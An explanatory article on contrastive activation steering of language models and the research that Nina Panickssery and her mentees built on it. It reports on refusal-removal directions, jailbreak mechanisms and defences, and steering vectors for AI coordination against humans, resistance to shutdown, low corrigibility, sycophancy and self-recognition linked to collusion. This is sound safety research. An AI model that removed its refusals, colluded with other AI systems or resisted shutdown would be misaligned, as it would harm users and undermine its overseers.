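# Contrastive activation steering as a first research project in Nina Panickssery's mentoring

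## How contrastive activation addition works and where it came from

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model produces text, a few lines of extra code add a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers that the model computes internally. This can make the model more or less flattering, or more or less likely to refuse requests. CAA belongs to a family of techniques called activation steering or activation engineering. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) named CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* and tested it on Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta had released for anyone to download.

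Nina Panickssery, the first author, came to AI research from software engineering at the payments company Stripe, according to MATS's biography *Nina Panickssery*. The paper grew out of Panickssery's time in the MATS programme in the summer of 2023, under Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Panickssery then joined Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts of newcomers, MATS reports. The paper appeared in August 2024 at ACL, a large computational linguistics conference, and won an Outstanding Paper Award. Panickssery was publishing as Nina Rimsky at the time, so the proceedings list it under Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), and later papers often cite it that way.

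MATS is a full-time program that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, and ran for four weeks of remote training and eight weeks of research in Berkeley, with a four-month extension. MATS now calls its participants fellows, operates in London as well as Berkeley, and provides a stipend, housing support and computing power. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, at 5 to 20 hours a week for three months. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects and required no earlier research experience.

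### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the result to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training sets the model's weights, which stay the same for every input. CAA changes only the activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each input.

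CAA builds on the picture of a transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, calculates something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is just the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Llama 2 7B Chat, the smaller of the two models in the CAA experiments, has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

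Because layers pass on information by adding to the stream, an experimenter can add to it in the same way. Whatever is added stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Steering also assumes that a trait such as sycophancy (putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy) corresponds to a direction in this 4,096-dimensional space, and that the direction is roughly the same whatever the conversation is about. If so, adding a vector in that direction should make the model show more of the trait.

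### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

The immediate forerunner of CAA was Activation Addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues described in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). It computed each steering vector from a single pair of prompts. For example, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then scaled the difference and added it to the activations near the start of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about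 2% without it.

A single pair of prompts isolates a concept poorly. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually appear in, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Turner and colleagues published examples of vectors that failed. Panickssery and colleagues judged that the method did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts, and objected that it had been tested only on GPT-2-XL. A later revision of Turner and colleagues' paper added newer models, including Llama 3.

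The remedy was to average over many pairs. In the forum post announcing the paper, Alexander Turner, who originated Activation Addition, credits Panickssery with this idea, the first code, and most of the experiments. Panickssery had published early results in forum posts in 2023. Two co-authors, Nick Gabrieli and Julian Schulz, were also MATS scholars supervised by Turner.

### The procedure

CAA takes five steps.

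1. Collect two-choice questions in which one answer shows the target behaviour and the other its opposite. One question on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Answer A consents and answer B declines.
2. Make two copies of each question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the opposite letter. The two texts form a contrast pair and differ in a single token.
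3. Run the model on both, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer L, at the position of the answer letter.
4. Subtract the negative recording from the positive one in each pair, and average the differences over all N pairs:

   v = (1/N) Σ [a(positive) − a(negative)]

5. When the model answers a user, add αv to the residual stream at layer L, at every token after the user's prompt. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the behaviour the other way.

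Activations are recorded at the answer letter. The letter A means nothing by itself, but Turner explains that at this point the model is "ready to explain" the choice. The authors checked this by fixing the letter and letting Llama 2 continue writing. It usually justified whichever answer it had been given, so the activations at that position plausibly represent the behaviour as well as the letter.

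A toy example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose the residual stream held two numbers, the first tracking the behaviour and the second something incidental. Three contrast pairs give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), which average to the steering vector (2, 0). Averaging keeps what the pairs share and cancels the incidental parts, whereas the first pair alone would have given (2, 1). If a token's residual stream holds (1, 4), adding the steering vector with a multiplier of 1 changes it to (3, 4), and a multiplier of −1 changes it to (−1, 4). The second number is unchanged in both cases.

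Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. If the second number had been 1 in every pair, the vector would have been (2, 1), and adding more pairs with the same flaw would not have helped. If the corrigible answer nearly always begins with "Yes", the corrigibility vector will contain some general tendency to say yes. Similarly, the answer letters cancel only if the behaviour is answer A about as often as answer B.

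Panickssery and her co-authors therefore plotted the activations in two dimensions before using a dataset. The points always separated by answer letter. In a usable dataset they also separated by behaviour, from about a third of the way through the layers; for refusal in the 7B model, this separation appeared abruptly at layer 10. Such a plot shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of answer, but not that the distinction is the one the researcher had in mind. Turner warned in a footnote that calling something a "corrigibility vector" does not guarantee that it captures the intended kind of corrigibility.

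### The experiments on Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in the 7 and 13 billion parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human feedback to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Most of the questions came from datasets that Anthropic had published, but the researchers had GPT-4 write new ones for hallucination and refusal. They held out 50 questions per behaviour for testing.

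Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing every layer with multipliers of 1 and −1 and looking for the largest effect on the test questions. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Choosing a layer on the same questions used for the results can exaggerate a method's effect, but the exaggeration here was probably slight. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose layers on one set of questions and measured the effect on another, for the same seven behaviours. Raj chose layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, and the average effect across four models was nearly identical on the two sets. Panickssery and colleagues kept the multipliers small because large ones degraded the text. They also rescaled the vectors to a common length, so that a multiplier of 1 adds a vector of the same size for every behaviour.

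The table gives their multiple-choice results for the 13B model, with steering at layer 13. Each score is the average probability the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. In the last two columns, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour, and what a high score means | Contrast pairs | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Prompt alone | Prompt and vector added |
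|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination: siding with other AI systems over humans | 360 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility: accepting correction | 290 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination: inventing or accepting falsehoods | 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward: preferring a small reward now to a larger one later | 950 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
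| Survival instinct: accepting shutdown (the label runs backwards) | 903 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with the user over being accurate | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal: declining requests | 408 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Subtracting the vector lowered all seven scores, and adding it raised all of them except sycophancy, the behaviour the paper opens with, which fell. The 7B model's sycophancy score also fell both ways, from 0.69 unsteered to 0.62 with the vector added and 0.54 with it subtracted. The effects on the other behaviours are large for such a simple operation. Corrigibility rose by 26 points with a vector made from fewer than 300 pairs.

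The steering vector alone beat the prompt alone on four behaviours and lost on three. Using both beat the prompt alone on five, and Panickssery and her colleagues stress this result because it shows that steering can add to the effect of a prompt. They concede that they tried only a handful of prompts and that better ones might close the gap. The sycophancy prompt, for instance, asked for "an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good" and did not mention deferring to the user's opinions. They see it as an advantage that CAA needs no hand-tuned prompt. But somebody has to choose the layer and the multiplier, and Turner and colleagues admitted that these settings make their own method less convenient than prompting.

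Multiple-choice scores matter little if the effect disappears in ordinary text. The authors therefore had the 7B model answer open questions and asked GPT-4 to rate each answer from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. In one of their examples a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector added at a multiplier of 2, the model called this a great idea, and with the vector subtracted it advised a balanced diet. The paper reports that steering moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction. At multipliers of 1 and −1 its average ratings are less uniform:

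- Myopic reward went from 1.65 unsteered to 4.38 with the vector added and 0.20 with it subtracted, and corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70 and 2.30.
- Sycophancy did respond in open text, though from a very low base: 0.58 unsteered, 1.26 added, 0.26 subtracted.
- Refusal hardly moved, staying between 4.60 and 4.62.
- AI coordination rose in both directions, from 0.26 to 0.94 and 0.58.

Panickssery and her coauthors note that using GPT-4 as a judge introduces errors of its own, since its ratings can depend on the wording of the instructions and its biases may differ from people's. They compared a sample of its ratings with their own and found that the two agreed well.

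They used MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, to test whether steering damages a model's general knowledge. They drew ten questions from each subject, cut them down to two options, and measured the average probability the 13B model assigned to the correct answer. It was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with the various vectors. They call the effect insignificant, which is generous, because random guessing would score 0.50 and a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the margin over guessing. The largest falls came from subtracting the hallucination and sycophancy vectors, the changes a developer would most want to make. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector helped slightly, by 0.02. Raj has since found that steering can lower mathematics scores even when it doesn't lower MMLU scores.

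The last comparison was with fine-tuning, the standard method of training a model's weights further on examples. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions that had produced the vectors. Fine-tuning alone raised the target behaviour more than steering alone for six of the seven behaviours on multiple-choice questions, and for five of the seven in open-ended text. Steering the fine-tuned models pushed the behaviour further in both directions for three of the seven. For refusal, adding the vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse lowered its rating from 5.34 to 4.42 instead of raising it.

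Steering's advantage over fine-tuning looks clearest for sycophancy, where fine-tuning left the open-text rating at zero. "Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" attributes this to a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to free text. But the fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, which is below chance, so it had not learned the original task either. The paper acknowledges that the fine-tuning settings were not optimised.

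An earlier run gives better evidence that steering adds to the effect of fine-tuning. Turner describes fine-tuned models that scored above 95% on held-out multiple-choice questions, with Claude 2 judging their open-ended answers. Fine-tuning alone raised the share of sycophantic answers from 8% to 12.5%, the vector alone raised it to 22%, and the two together raised it to 32.5%. The run could not show whether combining them also helps reduce sycophancy, because fine-tuning alone lowered the rate to 2% and the vector alone lowered it to 1%. A reader commented on the post that this left no measurable improvement for steering to add. Turner replied that, with both rates near zero, the data could not count against combining the methods either, and offered to repeat the test on harder questions.

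Fine-tuning for one behaviour took about ten minutes on two rented graphics processors. Computing a steering vector took about five minutes on one, because the model only has to process the contrast pairs and its weights don't change.

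## What Panickssery's mentees worked on

Panickssery has mentored in both MATS and SPAR, but nearly all of the work on public record comes from SPAR.

### The MATS listing

On MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page where mentors describe the projects they would like to supervise, Panickssery offered projects in two areas. One was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The other was adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave. She listed five directions:

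- using interpretability methods that work with concepts to steer and oversee language models after release;
- countering persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual character, and jailbreaks that rely on very long inputs;
- finding out how post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes a model's internal representations;
- machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, and attacks that test whether the knowledge is really gone;
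- better ways of extracting and detecting features in activations.

Only the first mentions steering. Panickssery described herself as flexible about the choice of project and was happy to discuss mentees' own ideas. She asked for experience with Python and PyTorch, a library for neural networks, and some experience of language model interpretability. On the same page, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told applicants that they needed no earlier experience in interpretability.

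The listing probably belongs to the winter 2024–25 cohort, because all five interpretability mentors MATS named for that cohort, including Panickssery and Nanda, appear on the page. The cohort ran from 6 January to 14 March 2025, according to *Apply to MATS 7.0*. MATS has not published who worked with Panickssery or what they produced.

The SPAR record is fuller and includes at least five projects. Dawn Lu's study of social bias and Sarah Ball's study of jailbreaks used steering vectors as their main method. Andy Arditi's work on refusal and Christopher Ackerman's work on self-recognition combined steering vectors with other techniques. Ackerman's later work with Panickssery on role embeddings did not use steering.

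### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues began in 2023 by asking which parts of Llama 2 7B Chat make it refuse a request. They mainly used activation patching, recording the model's activations on a harmful request and copying some of them into a run on a harmless one. They used 16 requests of each kind, all beginning "Tell me how to make a", so that only the object differed.

Six attention heads, components that move information between tokens, mattered most. When the researchers copied in the output of these heads at double strength, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. As a further check, they tried steering the model with a single direction, the average of the differences in the heads' outputs. Adding it made the model refuse to describe a smoothie.

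The project then moved to MATS, under a different mentor. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in 2024, places the work in Nanda's winter 2023–24 stream, with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor. The project originally aimed to trace the whole circuit behind refusal. The single direction was Arditi's fallback idea, based on partial results from that attempt.

The fallback became *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the residual stream that refusal depends on. Removing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Panickssery was one of the paper's seven authors, and it appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.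 According to its acknowledgements, the project grew out of her mentoring at SPAR.

It is unclear how much that mentoring contributed to the result. In a discussion of the preview, Panickssery wrote that she was "not in the research group". She also compared the new work with her own 2023 post on steering a model past refusal, where the method had made the text too incoherent to be useful. She argued that Arditi's group had removed refusal far more completely and with less damage to the text, compared several ways of finding the direction, and tested many models.

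### Social bias

The bias project followed the original CAA method most closely. In *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, Lu and Rimsky (2024) built vectors for gender, race and religion in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each contrast pair had one answer that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it. They took examples from StereoSet, an existing dataset, and added gender questions that they and GPT-4 had written. Then they had the model complete sentences such as "The woman worked as a". They posted the results as a preprint in February 2024.

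Adding a bias vector made the model refuse rather than give biased answers, at every strength they tried. The completions became more biased only when they also suppressed refusal. The bias vectors did seem to contribute to this, since suppressing refusal alone mostly gave bland answers such as "doctor, lawyer, or engineer". The race vector also affected completions about religion, and in one of them the model called a Muslim man a terrorist.

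Lu and Rimsky's evidence about behaviour is thin. They show one completion for each of seven prompts, with no score and no random vector for comparison. When they added the gender vector and suppressed refusal, the model made both the man and the woman doctors, which shows no gender bias.

Their comparison of the vectors themselves is more informative. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The gender and race vectors scored about 0.8 in the chat model and clearly less in the base model, the version before post-training. Lu and Rimsky suggest that training on human feedback may have made the model lose its nuanced understanding of separate biases, leaving a broad category of things to refuse. But the similarity may only reflect that all the bias vectors pointed partly away from refusal, which would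 make them similar even if the model could still tell the biases apart.

### Jailbreaks and a corrected test

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks use role play, some demand an unusual format, and some look like gibberish. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* whether these different types work the same way inside the model.

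They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and studied seven open chat models. For each type that worked well on a model, they computed a steering vector by contrasting the same requests with and without the jailbreak. The vectors resembled each other, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak.

The researchers then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted the vectors, one at a time, while the model answered. If each type worked in its own way, subtracting one type's vector should have little effect on the others. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that still succeeded after steering.

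| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors, average | Same vectors without their harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |

The random vector, a control of the same size as the others, stopped roughly a third of the jailbreaks just by disturbing the model. The jailbreak vectors did far better, and usually produced a direct refusal instead of a confused answer. Results were similar in three Llama models, though with at most 50 test cases for each.

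The last column shows a test of one explanation, that jailbreaks work by hiding a request's harmfulness from the model. Ball and her co-authors computed a harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless questions, and found that successful jailbreaks weakened the activations along it in most models. Removing this component from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective in three of the four models in the table, but hardly changed the result in MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues conclude that hiding harmfulness is a central mechanism, though not the only one. As a defence, the method stopped nearly every jailbreak in Qwen but lowered its MMLU score by 16 percentage points. The Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8 points.

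A reader found a weakness in one test in the first version, from June 2024. The gibberish strings had worked only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B, whereas their inventors had reported more than 95%. Panickssery replied that the team had reused existing strings and relied too much on the claim that they transfer between models and requests. The team could learn little about how successful jailbreaks work from ones that failed, so it reran the test with strings suited to the model and the request. The success rate on Vicuna 13B rose to 86%. The vector from the new strings stopped every jailbreak in the sample on the three models where the team used it, which strengthened the main finding.

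Another early observation was that more effective jailbreaks usually seemed to suppress harmfulness more. It came from Vicuna 13B, the only model in the first version. With more models, Ball and colleagues found no clear link. The final paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, the European counterpart of ACL.

### Self-recognition

Ackerman's project, also in SPAR, tested whether a language model can recognise its own writing. A model with this ability might collude with copies of itself, or detect whether it is in training or in use. But a model can pass a recognition test without recognising its own style, by picking the text that looks less human. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tried to distinguish between these two ways of passing. They presented the work at ICLR, another leading machine learning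 conference.

They had the chat model Llama 3 8B Instruct summarise articles and continue texts that people had begun, using four datasets of at least 1,000 texts each. In a paired test, the model saw its own text next to someone else's and chose the one it had written. In an individual test, it saw one text and answered whether it had written it. It was counted as correct if it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

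The strong paired results depended partly on text length. In three of the four datasets, the model's texts were longer than the human ones, and it used this as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could hardly distinguish its writing from that of other AI models, though it still did better than chance against human writing. The researchers also checked perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity would have been a useful clue, but the model's choices barely correlated with it.

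The base model provided another control. If general familiarity with human writing were enough, it should have done as well as the chat model. It stayed at chance in the individual test, where the chat model managed modest scores:

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia summaries and extracts | 52.3% | 49.5% |
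| Continuations of human texts | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The Wikipedia score is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Interim figures from 2024 were higher, at 58% to 83%. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model draws on experience with its own outputs gained during post-training.

An earlier check in the same project leaves some doubt about whether the paired test measures self-recognition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, was asked which of two texts an AI wrote. It identified Llama's texts more often than chance on all four datasets, and roughly matched or beat Llama on three. Models may also guess authorship from reputation. *Know Thyself?* (2025), a more sceptical study of self-recognition, found that models often associate high-quality text with GPT and Claude.

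Ackerman and Panickssery used contrast pairs to study how the chat model reached its judgments. They asked it to choose between answers such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it", varying the wording and balancing which answer was labeled A or B. They computed a steering vector from the 290 pairs of texts, out of 734, where the model judged both texts correctly. Averaging might have left in simple contrasts between A and B, yes and no, or "I" and "she", so they removed whatever the vector shared with these.

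With suitable multipliers at layers 14 to 16, adding the vector made the model claim every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. When shown a news report about election lawsuits, the unsteered model guessed that a journalist had written it, while the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

Ackerman and Panickssery used an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognising people's names to test whether the vector only made the model more agreeable. Adding the vector at layer 16 had no effect on this task, though subtracting it strongly had a modest effect. Deleting the vector's direction from the activations reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text. They also tried "coloring", which meant adding the vector only to the text being judged and not to the answer. This changed which text the model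 picked in the paired test, where the answers are not yes or no.

The vector controls the model's claims about authorship much better than it explains the model's unaided judgments. A text's activation of the vector accounted for only one or two percent of the variation in the model's confidence. Deleting the vector's direction from the texts lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The vector may therefore represent the style of chat assistants in general more than that of this particular model.

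### Role embeddings

Ackerman and Panickssery suggested that their vector might help when a user passes off invented text as the model's own earlier replies. Their later SPAR work on role embeddings addressed this problem with a different method, which they credit to Cem Anil. The method adds a vector to every token to mark whether the user or the assistant wrote it. The model learns to use this vector as a label through fine-tuning, and the vector does not come from contrast pairs.

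In early tests on Llama 3, role embeddings reduced many-shot jailbreaking more than fine-tuning alone did. In this attack, a user fills the prompt with made-up examples of an assistant misbehaving. Role embeddings also made the model worse at predicting number sequences. Panickssery's *Research* page lists the interim report on these tests, which the two posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, and a preprint from the same year, "Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking".

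## The case for steering as a first project, and Panickssery's later doubts

Panickssery does not appear to have publicly recommended steering as a first project. The arguments for it come from other people and from her own 2023 work, which went from a forum post to a conference paper within months.

Turner and colleagues called Activation Addition "lightweight" because it needs no optimisation, and pointed to the "rapid iteration" it allows. Theia Vogel, who wrote the blog post *Representation engineering*, released a software package that makes steering vectors in under sixty seconds. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) shared the post and called such vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply".

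To try steering, a beginner needs an open model and a few hundred short texts, but doesn't have to train anything. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it fits on one graphics processor (GPU). When the code works, the model's answers change visibly, and a bug often leaves them unchanged or turns them into gibberish. The beginner can then adjust the effect by changing the multiplier. They also learn to record activations, compare them and intervene on them, which most interpretability projects require. They can start from the code that Panickssery and colleagues published under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

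### One cycle and what it costs

Suppose a newcomer wants to steer sycophancy in a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. They write 300 contrast pairs, probably with a language model's help, and set aside 50 more questions for testing. They run the model on both halves of each pair and record the activations at every layer, so a single pass through the pairs gives 32 candidate vectors.

Next they test all 32 layers with multipliers of 1 and −1, as in the CAA paper. At the best layer, they try several multipliers on open-ended questions and have a second model score the answers. Panickssery and colleagues noted that choosing the layer before the multiplier can miss the best layer, because activations grow with depth and different layers may need different multipliers.

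Panickssery's first experiment took about 30 minutes to process 5,000 pairs of texts on one A100, a data-centre GPU, or between five and six texts a second. The table's running-time estimates assume the same speed for the multiple-choice questions and 25 tokens a second for open answers.

| Step | Amount of work | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute a vector for every layer | 600 texts | 2 |
| Sweep layers, with one unsteered run | 3,250 questions | 10 |
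| Write open answers at five strengths | 250 answers of 100 tokens | 17 |

The whole cycle takes about half an hour of GPU time, plus 250 calls to the scoring model. Fine-tuning would take slightly less GPU time. At the speed Panickssery and colleagues reported, training on 300 examples would take about 6 minutes. Training one model towards sycophancy and another away from it would take 12, and collecting 50 open answers from each of them and from the original would add 10, for a total of 22. Fine-tuning takes longer than steering only if the newcomer also searches for good training settings. Trying three learning rates, for example, would bring the total to about 46 minutes. The CAA paper's timings, which favoured steering, left out the search for a layer and a strength.

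GPU time is therefore a weak reason to prefer steering to fine-tuning a small model. Memory is a better one, since ordinary fine-tuning stores an adjustment for every weight as well as the weights themselves. Steering saves much more computing when the alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. According to *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a participant's account, MATS budgeted $1,000 of computing per fellow per week, and a few fellows who ran reinforcement learning experiments spent over $40,000 in three months. A newcomer outside such a programme could not attempt experiments on that scale.

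### Panickssery's posts in 2023

In her first post on steering, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* (2023), Panickssery used 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's sycophancy questions, in which an invented user describes themselves and gives an opinion, to build a vector at layer 29 of the base version of Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, subtracting the vector made the model's answers more accurate, and adding it made them less accurate. Asked what would happen if a penny dropped from the Empire State Building struck you, the model answered that "you would be killed" with the vector added and that "you would be fine" with it subtracted.

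The vector came from questions about opinions but changed answers about facts, so Panickssery inferred that agreeing with people's opinions and repeating their misconceptions partly share a cause inside the model.

Readers soon suggested other explanations. One pointed out that many TruthfulQA questions have two obvious answers, the popular one and the literally true one, so almost any disturbance might switch the model from one to the other. They suggested comparing the result with the effects of unrelated vectors, such as one for big and small, and of a prompt describing a pedantic professor. Another reader asked whether subtracting the vector just made the model contrarian, so that it would argue for small government to a liberal and for big government to a conservative.

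On 9 August she posted a follow-up, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (2023), in which she switched to the chat model. Several of the vectors she built at layers 21 to 28 worked. Most layers from 10 to 20 had no significant effect on a small test set, with layer 15 as the exception. Yet the December paper found the largest effects in the same model around layer 13. The two experiments used different test questions and multiplier scales, so they don't strictly conflict, but anyone relying on the August post would have looked for the strongest effects too late in the model.

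A reader of the follow-up also asked where the unsteered results were. Panickssery ran the missing comparison and posted it in the comments. Subtracting the vector had much less effect than adding it, and steering at layers 28 to 30 had no effect on that dataset. Because the experiment was cheap, she could answer an objection by running the test, a benefit the cost estimate leaves out.

A week later, in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, Panickssery turned to the contrast pairs. She had noticed that the sycophancy vector made the model more likely to pick A over B, or to agree with a statement, even when the question was neutral. She advised researchers to check three things before building a vector:

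- whether the activations form separate clusters for the behaviour and its opposite;
- whether the format concentrates the relevant information in a few tokens, where the researcher can record it;
- whether the model, left to continue the text, writes something that fits the behaviour.

She also warned that a sycophancy test needs true statements as well as false ones, because otherwise a model can seem less sycophantic simply by disagreeing with everything. She had already seen that reducing sycophancy in the chat model occasionally caused factual errors because the model disagreed more.

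Panickssery's experience supports the claim that steering gives quick first results, but turning them into the December paper took several more months and five co-authors. She was also an experienced software engineer, so someone learning to program at the same time should expect slower progress.

### Truthfulness or contradiction?

The question about contrarianism came up again in January 2026, in a project for an application to MATS. *Sycophancy Steering* (2026) describes an experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The experiment tested whether a vector that reduces sycophancy makes the model more truthful or only makes it contradict people.

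The applicant collected 50 plausible misconceptions, such as the belief that glass is a slow-moving liquid, and paired each with the truth. Every prompt stated its claim confidently and ended with "Right?". To build the vector, the applicant added either "Actually" or "Yes" after the prompt, recorded the activations at that word, and subtracted the "Yes" activations from the "Actually" ones. The applicant then steered at layer 15 and hand-graded the answers for 38 misconceptions and 20 true statements.

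| Steering | Misconceptions rejected | Correct on misconceptions | True statements rejected | Correct on true statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 60% | 0% | 95% |
| Multiplier 3 | 90% | 71% | 15% | 85% |
| Multiplier 5 | 100% | 84% | 55% | 45% |

If users are right as often as they are wrong, the model's overall accuracy is about 78% without steering, 78% at a multiplier of 3 and 65% at a multiplier of 5. Steering at 3 replaced one kind of error with another, and steering at 5 made the model worse, so the second and third columns alone make the method look more successful than it was. The applicant concluded, "I did not isolate a 'truth direction'", and described the vector as one for contradiction or refusal.

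The applicant's contrast pairs made this outcome likely. "Actually" always marked a correction and "Yes" always marked compliance, so averaging could not separate honesty from a general habit of objecting. CAA reduces this problem by balancing its answer letters. A fairer test would include true statements, where "Yes" is the honest reply, and subtract the activations for wrong replies from those for right ones. The result is good evidence about this vector, but it doesn't show that contrast pairs can never capture truthfulness.

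In a second experiment, the applicant forced the model to begin with "Yes" and counted how often it then corrected itself. It did so on 9 of the 38 misconceptions without steering and on 17 with a multiplier of 5. One prompt included the false claim that 15 plus 15 equals 30 in base 7, where the right answer is 33. The unsteered model defended the error, while the steered one wrote "wait, no" and corrected it. The applicant took this as a sign that the vector affects the model's reasoning rather than just blocking the word "Yes". That may be so, but the vector could also have made the model contrarian. The applicant ran this test only on misconceptions, so it doesn't show whether the steered model would also take back a "Yes" to a true statement.

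The applicant also tried ten prompts each in French and Chinese. Steering raised the number of rejections by two in French and lowered it by one in Chinese, which is too little to support the applicant's view that the vector depends on English wording.

This is one applicant's report, with small samples and no random vector for comparison. Its best feature is the set of 20 prompts with true statements, the check that Panickssery called for in 2023. Without them, the applicant would probably have reported that steering cures sycophancy.

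### Panickssery's doubts in October 2025

Three months before that application, Panickssery had questioned a common reason for doing such research. In comments on the forum LessWrong, she wrote that papers on steering models' behaviour make her "slightly cringe at the naiveté of the idea". She objected that developers train a model at great expense and then adjust its activations with a hand-made rule, when they could find better data or change the reward and train for the behaviour they want. The approach seemed to her to conflict with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human insight.

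Panickssery had faced a similar objection in 2023, when a reader commenting on *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* argued that Meta had probably never tried to train obvious sycophancy out of Llama 2. The reader's argument was that people can easily recognise the kind of sycophancy in Anthropic's dataset, so ordinary training with clear instructions to the raters should remove most of it. On this view, steering is just another way of pushing a model towards some examples and away from others, and there is no special reason to expect it to generalise better.

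In 2025, though, Panickssery also gave a reason to continue. Some changes may be easiest to express in the concepts the model has formed over an enormous amount of training. A developer may not know how to describe such a change in a prompt or collect examples of it for fine-tuning. Changing the model's internal state directly might be the "cleanest" method.

One reader had assumed that steering was meant for safety and scientific understanding, not for improving what models can do. Panickssery replied that her doubt was about steering "for controlling behavior in production", whether to make a model truthful or to make it write in a certain style. She was not talking about using it to provoke bad behaviour during evaluations, or to test hypotheses about a model's workings by intervening on them.

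The same reader's answer to "why not just train?" was that training doesn't always instil what the developer intended. A model rewarded for good behaviour may end up with goals that differ from the reward. This is a serious problem for training, but it doesn't clearly favour steering, because contrast pairs can also fail to capture what the researcher intended. The January applicant wanted a vector for honesty and got one for contradiction.

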